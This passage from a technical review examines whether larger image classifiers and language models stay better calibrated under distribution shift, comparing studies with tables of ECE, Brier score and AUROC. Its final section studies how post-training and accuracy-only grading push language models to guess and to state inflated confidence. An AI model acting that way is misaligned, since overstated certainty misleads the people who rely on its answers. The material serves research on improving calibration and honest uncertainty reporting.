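| ViT-base | 87 | 90.9 | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| ConvNeXt-small | 50 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 89 | 92.4 | 77.2 | 15.2 |

If both vision transformers (ViT) were calibrated on the familiar styles and their confidence stayed the same on the new one, their calibration gaps would equal their lost accuracy, 0.263 for the small model and 0.210 for the larger one. If both instead lowered their confidence by half of the lost accuracy, the gaps would be about 0.13 and 0.105. In either case, the larger model would have the smaller gap even though its confidence reflected the loss of accuracy no better. Naganuma and colleagues did not adjust ECE for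 accuracy, so this could explain their trend.

The table also shows that size explains only part of the accuracy loss. ConvNeXt-small has fewer parameters than ResNet-152 but lost 8.5 fewer points of accuracy. ConvNeXt has both a newer convolutional design and a newer training recipe, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

Two families of large models did not follow the trend in ECE, and neither was especially accurate. The VGG networks, a convolutional design from 2015, have 133 to 144 million parameters but classified only 69 to 72 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, near the bottom of the hundred models. The other family was MLP-Mixer. Its larger model had more than three times as many parameters as the smaller one but was less accurate on ImageNet, at 72.1 against 76.6 percent. When extra parameters did not improve accuracy in these families, they did not improve calibration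 either.

Accuracy does not explain every exception. Naganuma and colleagues also tested three CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, without fine-tuning them. Their accuracy was nearly comparable to that of the other models, but their ECE rose with the size of the image encoder. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since two of the encoders were ResNets and the third was a transformer.

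Their results also suggest that the pretraining method matters. Vision transformers pretrained with labels had lower ECE under shift than transformers of the same size pretrained without them. On pathology slides from a different hospital, every model was more than 90 percent accurate and had an ECE near zero, so larger models had little room to improve.

### Models that start out underconfident

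Some recent classifiers have a lower calibration error on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Hekler and colleagues compared three older models (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer models were more accurate, but on ordinary images they were worse calibrated because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the ordinary images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for the vision transformer.

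The newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on new photographs gathered by ImageNet's procedure than on the original photographs, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The newer models' ECE also fell as synthetic corruption became more severe. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. This offset some of the newer models' initial underconfidence, and ConvNeXt was still underconfident under the most severe shifts.

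For underconfident models like these, the signed drift is more informative than a falling ECE. Hekler and colleagues report that the newer models drifted slightly towards overconfidence and the older ones drifted much further. This suggests progress, but they tested only one size of each design, so they cannot attribute it to scale.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift when a model starts out underconfident. On ordinary photographs it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 by raising its confidence, but the original underconfidence would have offset the overconfidence that a shift causes. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. More flexible recalibration methods also worsened calibration. Temperature scaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on the new photographs but worsened it on those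 selected for fooling a ResNet, while the older ResNet and vision transformer improved on both. Even after recalibration, the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift.

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Estimates of ECE must be very noisy on the smallest dataset, but the ranking was the same on the largest. Minderer and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on everyday photographs.

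These four comparisons were in-distribution. For the skin lesions, the researchers also corrupted the test images in 15 ways, some specific to clinical photography, such as black corners. ECE rose along with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under corruption on ImageNet. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE.

The designs had not changed, so Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning removed the initial underconfidence, in which case ECE would rise under shift as usual, however the model was pretrained.

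### Medical scanners, new locations and other natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions are easy to control, but they may not resemble the shifts that occur in real use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore studied eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, retinal photographs from other countries and equipment, wildlife pictures from new locations, and drawings in place of photographs. On each task, they trained six designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models (large pretrained models intended for reuse), each with five training losses, for a total of 420 models.

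The calibration advantage of the fine-tuned foundation models held both in-distribution and under shift. Because these models were also larger than most of the others, Roschewitz and colleagues examined size separately in an appendix. Among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to worsen with size. The researchers then compared two copies of the same vision transformer, one trained from scratch and one initialized with weights from the foundation model DINOv2. The pretrained copy was better calibrated with the same number of parameters, so they attribute the advantage to pretraining.

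The comparison between the two copies is well controlled, but the trend with size is less so, because the six designs differ in backbone as well as number of parameters. They range from MobileNet, which is small enough for a phone, to a full vision transformer. Vision transformers usually need a lot of data, and some of the training sets had fewer than 40,000 images, so the largest network may be poorly calibrated because it had too little data for its design.

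The study also tested whether changing the training loss could improve calibration under shift. One of the five losses combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, a term that rewards the network for spreading its probability across classes. Without recalibration, models trained from scratch with this loss had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, their ECE was half that of models trained with the standard loss. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, though, no loss consistently beat the standard one, and the improvement under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution.

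The most effective recalibration method for a single model was to add unrelated images to the calibration data. The procedure uses photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, labels each with equal probability for every class, and fits one temperature to the combined set. The textures raise the temperature because the best prediction for them is maximum uncertainty, and this makes the model less confident about every image. Under shift, plain temperature scaling with these textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose. It worked even on medical images, which look nothing like textures, but it sometimes made in-distribution calibration substantially worse.

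One method adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the network's representation of it lies from those of the training examples. It helped considerably on mammograms, harmed some models on pathology slides and made little difference on several other tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues also formed ensembles by choosing three trained classifiers at random. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results in the study. Scaling each member's confidence before averaging worked better under shift, while scaling the averaged prediction worked better in-distribution. Adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree. Scaling afterwards would undo that reduction, and adding textures would lower confidence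 too far.

### Why the studies disagree

Minderer and colleagues found that some of the most accurate recent models were also among the best calibrated, whereas Hekler and colleagues found that newer and more accurate models were worse calibrated in-distribution. Most of this conflict, the sharpest among these studies, disappears after temperature scaling, when ECE on ordinary photographs is 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision transformer. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because one used 100 bins and the other 15. The models' initial confidence accounts for the conflict, since raw ECE depends heavily on the average confidence that a training recipe produces. Newer recipes use more regularisation and data augmentation, which may explain the newer models' underconfidence, but none of these studies isolated the cause.

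Several of the remedies also work like label smoothing, by making a model underconfident on familiar images. Adding textures to the calibration data does this, and scaling the members of an ensemble before averaging them probably does too. Such a model is well calibrated at only one strength of shift. That can be sensible for a hospital that knows its new scanner will reduce accuracy by about ten points, but these remedies do not help the model recognise which images are unfamiliar.

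The evidence on pretraining is more consistent than it first appears. Minderer et al. found no benefit from extra pretraining data in-distribution, where fine-tuning on ImageNet had already supplied the relevant examples. Naganuma et al. and Roschewitz et al. found a benefit under shift, where the fine-tuning data lacked such examples. These results fit the idea that pretraining helps by covering inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar. That is probably not the whole explanation, because pretraining also helped on mammograms and pathology slides, which are rare in general image collections. However, one of the five foundation models used on the medical tasks had trained on biomedical images.

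The amount of training data also helps explain why size has opposite effects in different studies. Guo and colleagues compared networks of different sizes trained on the same dataset, as did Roschewitz and colleagues when they trained networks from scratch. Adding parameters without adding data could damage calibration, according to the argument by Błasiok and colleagues. The larger models that did well under shift had usually been pretrained on millions of other images.

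No backbone was always the best calibrated. Vision transformers were better calibrated than ResNets on everyday photographs, but transformers were worse calibrated than convolutional networks on medical images. MLP-Mixer was among the best families when pretrained on at least 300 million images. In the study by Naganuma and colleagues, which used versions pretrained on about 14 million images, it was an exception to the scaling trend. The choice of backbone can clearly affect calibration, but the best choice seems to depend on the data.

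The best evidence about size itself comes from comparing models within pretrained families, where the calibration of larger models usually deteriorated more slowly under shift. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if the models were equally accurate. Minderer and colleagues came closest to testing this by adjusting log loss and the Brier score for classification error, but they used the adjustment mainly to compare different families.

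The trend that Naganuma and colleagues found can't continue indefinitely either, because an ECE that fell by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. An ECE of 0.10 that fell by 0.03 with each tenfold increase, for instance, would reach zero after little more than three such increases. The line must therefore flatten somewhere beyond 600 million parameters or already be flattening. As with the invented curves earlier, we can't tell from models in the tested range how high the floor would be.

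## Are larger pretrained language models better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks?

Among base models, which have learned only to predict text, larger ones are often better calibrated than smaller ones on multiple-choice questions. By another measure, though, models with under a billion parameters are already well calibrated. Few of the tests involve a shift that anyone can verify, which weakens most of the evidence about base models. Researchers who train an image classifier know which photographs they used, so they can test it on photographs from another source. A language model may have trained on much of the internet, including trivia, court judgments, chemistry lectures and computer code, and its developers often keep the details private, so it is hard to find a task that is certainly new to the model.

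### What counts as unfamiliar

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as blurry for models trained on web-scale text, but some shifts clearly remain. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject and task, highly specialised jargon, and words that change meaning, such as a negative word becoming slang for something good. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the prompt style, tools and scoring rule can also change while the subject stays familiar. The same book warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

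Researchers therefore use substitutes for a known shift, but none guarantees that the material is unfamiliar to the model. A newly written task may still resemble quizzes on the internet. Specialist questions cover rare material, but it may still have been in the training data. Text written after training ended still consists mostly of old words, and many of its facts are old. Researchers also train a predictor of the language model's accuracy on one task and test the predictor on others. They then know what the predictor was trained on, but they still don't know what the language model was trained on.

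Researchers can be certain that a task is unfamiliar to a model if the model is small enough to train from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and introduces typos into a chosen share of the words. The paper studies what happens inside the model, but researchers could use the same set-up to measure calibration at several model sizes.

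### Multiple-choice questions

The founding study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company Anthropic. It tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The researchers listed the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and from separate tests of academic knowledge, logic, reading comprehension and common misconceptions.

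Kadavath and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell in almost all cases as models grew. The largest model was well calibrated even on difficult logic questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the tasks in BIG Bench. This suggests that rising accuracy does not explain all of the improvement with size, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is across tasks rather than across models.

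The good results depended on the format. Calibration was poorer when the models had to write out an answer in full instead of a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, became much less accurate and its calibration deteriorated. It gave the new option too little probability, and solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. This is the closest of their multiple-choice experiments to a controlled shift, since the questions stayed the same and only one option changed.

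The trend with size is less regular in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested two sizes of base model from each of three families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. It measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the answer letters, from the probability it gave "true" when asked whether a given option was correct, and from a percentage it wrote down.

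| Base model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, answer letters | ECE, "true" | ECE, written percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

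The larger Llama model was better calibrated by every measure, and the larger Gemma model was worse by every measure. Gemma's Brier score for the answer letters still improved with size, from 0.197 to 0.142, because the larger model was so much more accurate. (These figures cover all four options for each question, so they are not comparable with an ECE for the top answer alone.)

A much broader survey, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit from size. It tested 80 models on a harder version of MMLU. Within the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were better calibrated, though the gains levelled off and the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive. Post-trained Qwen3 models were also better calibrated than base ones, the reverse of what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues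 found.

The difference probably comes from how the studies measured confidence. One of the measures in the broader survey averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, including a short piece of reasoning. If a model gives probability 0.99 to each of 19 wording tokens and 0.5 to the answer letter, its measured confidence is 0.96, even though its probability for the answer is only 0.5. The survey's other two measures use a percentage or hedging words that the model is prompted to write, which base models haven't been trained to do. The survey's trend with size may therefore partly reflect how well the models handle the prompt.

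### Solved examples in the prompt

People often adapt a base model to a task by putting solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the first LLaMA models and found that the examples could raise accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) together. Without examples, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 39 percent of questions correctly on the science test OpenBookQA, with an ECE of 0.036. With one example, its accuracy rose to 56 percent and its ECE to 0.231. When the model had to label film reviews as positive or negative, one example raised its accuracy from 61 to 93 percent and its ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, its ECE on the reviews fell back to 0.080.

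The table gives the results with four examples in the prompt, by model size in billions of parameters.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 7 (%) | Accuracy, 30 (%) | ECE, 7 | ECE, 13 | ECE, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 77.7 | 82.1 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Textual inference (CB) | 69.1 | 81.4 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.192 |
| Textual inference (RTE) | 65.3 | 74.8 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Film reviews | 91.7 | 96.4 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.112 |
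| CommonsenseQA | 40.6 | 64.4 | 0.238 | 0.310 | 0.283 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.4 | 64.8 | 0.130 | 0.191 | 0.206 |
| StrategyQA | 56.2 | 67.2 | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.161 |
| School science | 36.2 | 64.6 | 0.203 | 0.284 | 0.206 |

The largest model was more accurate than the smallest on all eight datasets, but it was not reliably better calibrated. Its ECE was lower on four datasets and higher on the other four, though by less than 0.005 on two of those.

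The direction of the errors also differed between tasks. On the film reviews, the largest model was right 96.4 percent of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.036 of its ECE of 0.112, and the rest must be underconfidence. On the last four datasets, which test reasoning, Zhang and colleagues report consistent overconfidence. The two larger models made nearly all their predictions on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA with confidence above 0.8, although at least a third were wrong. In those tests the solved examples also contained written explanations, so adding the first example changed how the model answered as well as the information it had about the task.

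### A predictor of "I know the answer"

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor on one task and tested it on others, which gives a better-defined shift. They called its output P(IK), for the probability that "I know". For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from the model and calculated the share that were right. They then added an output to the network and fine-tuned the whole network to predict that share from the question alone.

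On new trivia questions, the larger predictors were very well calibrated and the smallest had higher error. The other tests were arithmetic, writing Python functions, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The table compares two predictors that use the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other on all the tasks except GSM8K.

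| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that good ranking can carry over to a new task without good calibration. The predictor trained on trivia separated arithmetic problems the model could solve from ones it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928, which was even better than its result on trivia. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities for nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering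 50 percent.

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger predictors generalised better to arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, with AUROC generally rising and calibration tending to improve. But calibration outside trivia was often poor even at 52 billion parameters, mostly because the predictors were underconfident. They report exact figures only for the largest model and plot the rest. They tried only the largest model on GSM8K, which was too hard for the others.

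Adding three more training tasks repaired calibration on LAMBADA, which increasing the model's size had not done, though LAMBADA was then no longer unfamiliar. Calibration also improved on GSM8K, which was still new to the predictor, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Someone relying on the predictor for a new task could not have known in advance whether to adjust its probabilities up or down.

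One reason for the poor transfer may be that such predictors mostly learn which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of 12 billion parameters with different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its predictor gave an average probability of 0.463 and the second model's predictor gave 0.409. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. Each predictor therefore contained some information about its own model, but the gap between the two predictors was only about six percentage points. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that predictors of correctness transfer better to other model families than to other datasets.

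However, the predictors reflected more than general difficulty. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18 percent. Adding a Wikipedia article containing the answer to the prompt raised it to 78 percent, although the predictors had been trained without such articles.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues later tested a simpler predictor in *No Answer Needed* (2025). They averaged a model's internal activations separately over trivia questions it answered correctly and those it got wrong, then scored new questions by where their activations fell along the line between the two averages. The method transferred to questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums, but hardly at all to GSM8K, where AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across six models.

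Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal was strongest and most consistent in their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. That model had the highest AUROC on medals, at 0.77 compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the others, but four smaller models did better on birth years. Most of the six models had been post-trained, only one was that large, and AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration, so these results are weak evidence on whether size improves a base model's calibration.

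### Confidence from the meaning of sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues found that larger base models were no better calibrated than small ones, because the small ones were already well calibrated. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, they drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets were mathematical (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). SimpleQA's questions were hard for two of OpenAI's models.

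| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated on nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Their explanation starts from the idea that pretraining removes any miscalibration that a simple correction could fix. To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris" from 70 to 60 percent, a model has to adjust the probability of its first word, before the wording is fixed. It can only do this if it can already predict which answer it will give. That is easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a long calculation, where the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

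To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) answered in full sentences. Size may therefore matter until a model is large enough to anticipate its own answers.

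The apparent conflict between underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning and the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found probably comes from measuring confidence at different moments. In the first case, confidence is the share of reasoning chains that lead to the same answer. If 30 of 50 chains agree, confidence is 0.6, so the model looks underconfident if such answers are almost always right. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the probability of the answer after a single chain. By then the model has usually committed to one option in its written explanation, so that option's probability is high even if the explanation is wrong.

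Post-training does not always damage calibration. In one line of models based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned to imitate good answers was better calibrated than the version further trained on people's preferences between answers. Imitation, like pretraining, uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, while preference training does not use one. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback in three tests. A single temperature may not work as well when models write their confidence as a percentage. For one instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

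Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy in base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish training details. Some models with a billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated. Larger models are more useful, though, because they can be confident more often and still be right. A calibrated model that is right on 20 percent of questions has an average confidence of about 20 percent, so its confidence mostly indicates that its answers are unreliable.

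Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because small models have trouble with the format. To choose a letter, a model must connect it with the right option, which it doesn't have to do when answering freely. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two results but do not test its cause.

Distribution shift matters here because the argument assumes, as described earlier, that the model's loss is locally optimal on each test set separately. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the pretraining data as a mixture that includes material like each test. A model can then be calibrated on every part of the mixture if it can anticipate its own answers and recognise which part a question belongs to. If the mixture lacks a kind of question, nothing in pretraining pushes the model to correct its confidence on it.

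They name TruthfulQA as a test that breaks this assumption, so miscalibration there would not surprise them. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but with lettered answer options. The two are compatible because a model can be well calibrated even without a guarantee. The add-on test would not reveal miscalibration, because a model that reliably repeats a popular misconception can predict its own answer perfectly and still be wrong.

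### Text the model wrote itself

Every base model undergoes a distribution shift when it writes more than a few words, because it was trained to predict the next token of human text but is now continuing its own. Cao and colleagues measured the effect by giving base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters the opening of an encyclopedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and letting them write up to 1,024 tokens. A calibrated model's uncertainty at each step would roughly match its log loss on human text, but these models became steadily more uncertain as they wrote.

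Their explanation is that a model occasionally produces something it saw only once in training, and then has little information about what should follow. In a simplified version where the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing an item seen only once in m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at about 1.5 for code, so ten times more data should reduce the chance by a little over half. For prose, α is close to 1, so more data should barely help, because new rare items keep appearing.

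The measurements roughly agree. In the two newer families of models, calibration error fell by about 55 percent for code but only about 26 percent for prose with each tenfold increase in parameters. In the two older families, it fell by about 37 percent for code and hardly at all for prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their pretraining data changed, which would again mean that data matters as much as size.

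### How much of this evidence concerns shift

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the evidence on how calibration scales mixed, but says larger models tend to be better calibrated before training on human feedback. That is a fair description of base models on multiple-choice questions. Larger models also tend to be better at ranking questions by how likely they are to answer them correctly. But the calibration of sampled answers hardly depends on size, and a model's uncertainty about its own prose improves slowly with size, if at all.

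Most of these results come from tests that may resemble the pretraining data, and the prompts often made the tests more familiar by including solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues took their examples from the test sets, and Nakkiran and colleagues put five in every prompt. Such examples are labelled data from the new task, which a strict test of distribution shift would withhold. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, calibration was poor without examples and reasonably good with 20. But on their lettered multiple-choice questions, calibration was usually good even without examples.

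Only two of these lines of work, on the trivia predictor and on the models' own text, have a well-defined shift. In both, size helped on some material but left large errors on other material. Neither shows how well calibrated a base model's confidence in its ordinary answers remains on a kind of question absent from its training. Testing that would require base models that differ only in size, training data open to inspection, and a kind of question shown to be absent from that data. The Pythia models would be a natural starting point because their training details are public, though the largest has only 12 billion parameters.

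## Does the overconfidence of deployed language models come from training rather than size?

People mostly use language models that developers have trained beyond the base model to follow instructions, satisfy human raters or get answers right. This post-training can make a well-calibrated model overconfident without changing its size or design. Proponents of the third view in the dispute argue that post-training and the way tests grade answers cause much of the error that others blame on size or architecture. Experiments that change only the training support this view, though they leave some error under distribution shift unexplained.

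The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the same model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities it gave the answer letters was 0.007 before and 0.074 after. Architecture, number of parameters and pretraining data cannot explain this tenfold increase, because they were the same. Nakkiran and colleagues later found overconfidence in many other post-trained models. But OpenAI made the comparison on only one familiar kind of test, so it doesn't show whether post-training also makes calibration worsen more under shift.

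A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning can have this effect. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and these are the true chances that each is correct. Log loss is lowest if the model keeps those probabilities. Now suppose training pays one point for a correct answer. A model that chooses A with probability p earns on average

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

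which is highest at p = 1. The model should therefore always choose A, and its token probability becomes 100 percent for an answer that is right 60 percent of the time. Developers usually penalise large departures from the original model, so the probability stops short of 100 percent, but the reward still pushes it upwards.

### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests encourage models to guess. Most of the prominent tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

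Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines to answer the rest. Another gets the same 600 right but guesses on the other 400 and gets 10 percent of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model scores 640 and ranks higher, despite giving 360 wrong answers. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score 280 and the first model would still score 600.

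If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, answering with confidence p scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state the break-even confidence, so that a model can decide when to answer. They want existing tests graded this way, because adding a few honesty tests would do little while the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

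The argument explains why models seldom decline to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why they claim to be confident. Accuracy-only grading doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could guess every time and write "10 percent" beside each guess without losing a point. Something else must determine how much confidence models state.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested how such a reward affects stated confidence. They taught two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write a confidence after each answer, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics problems. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers and keeping to the required format, while others also rewarded accurate confidence. No version included training on the three other tests in the table: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual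 questions). The figures are ECEs.

| Parameters | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None beyond format | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7 billion | Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7 billion | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7 billion | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion | None beyond format | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
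| 30 billion | Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30 billion | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only correctness increased ECE on every test at both model sizes, and more on the unfamiliar tests than on mathematics. The calibration gap between mathematics and GPQA roughly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.40 in the smaller model and from 0.11 to 0.24 in the larger one. Unlike the GPT-4 comparison, these results show that training made calibration worse under shift as well as in general.

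After this training, the larger model's stated confidence seems to have been nearly 100 percent for every answer. Its Brier score on GPQA was 0.399 and its error rate was 0.401, and the two would be equal if its confidence were always 100 percent. They were also nearly equal on the other three tests. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 on all four, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was already poor before the training, between 0.58 and 0.63.

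### Training that rewards calibration

The method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025). It adds a Brier score to the usual reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is c − (q − c)². For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average reward is

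p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model is rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. The first term is still largest for the answer most likely to be correct. With the two answers from the earlier example, the model receives 0.36 for choosing A and stating 60 percent confidence, but only 0.16 for choosing B and stating 40 percent.

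The reward needs both parts because a model rewarded for calibration alone could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them.

Finlay and colleagues propose CALIBER, a method in which the model states its confidence both before and after it reasons about a problem. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one. During training it attempts each problem several times, and the target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that succeed. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.75. The second confidence is about the answer the model gave, so its target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ECEs in the table use this second confidence.

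Both methods reduced calibration error on tasks they had not trained on. Averaged over the three unfamiliar tests, CALIBER's ECE was 0.16 for the smaller model and 0.18 for the larger one. Without reinforcement learning for correctness or calibration, the averages were 0.47 and 0.48. Changing the reward affected ECE far more than a fourfold difference in size did, but the two models also have different designs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

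On GPQA, the larger model answered 58.0 percent of questions correctly with CALIBER and 59.9 percent with correctness-only training, so the improvement in calibration didn't come from better answers. Its AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.73, so its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as well as lower on average. This improvement didn't require an uncertainty component.

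ECE makes the gains on some tests look more impressive than they were. With CALIBER, the smaller model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 38.2 percent, its average accuracy. On TriviaQA, its score of 0.173 was much better than the 0.233 it would have got from a constant confidence.

The SimpleQA results show that this training was far from solving the problem. Both models answered only about 5 percent of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 5 percent would have given a Brier score below 0.05, but with CALIBER the models scored 0.163 and 0.214. They became much less overconfident, but their average confidence was probably still around 35 percent for the smaller model and 45 percent for the larger one.

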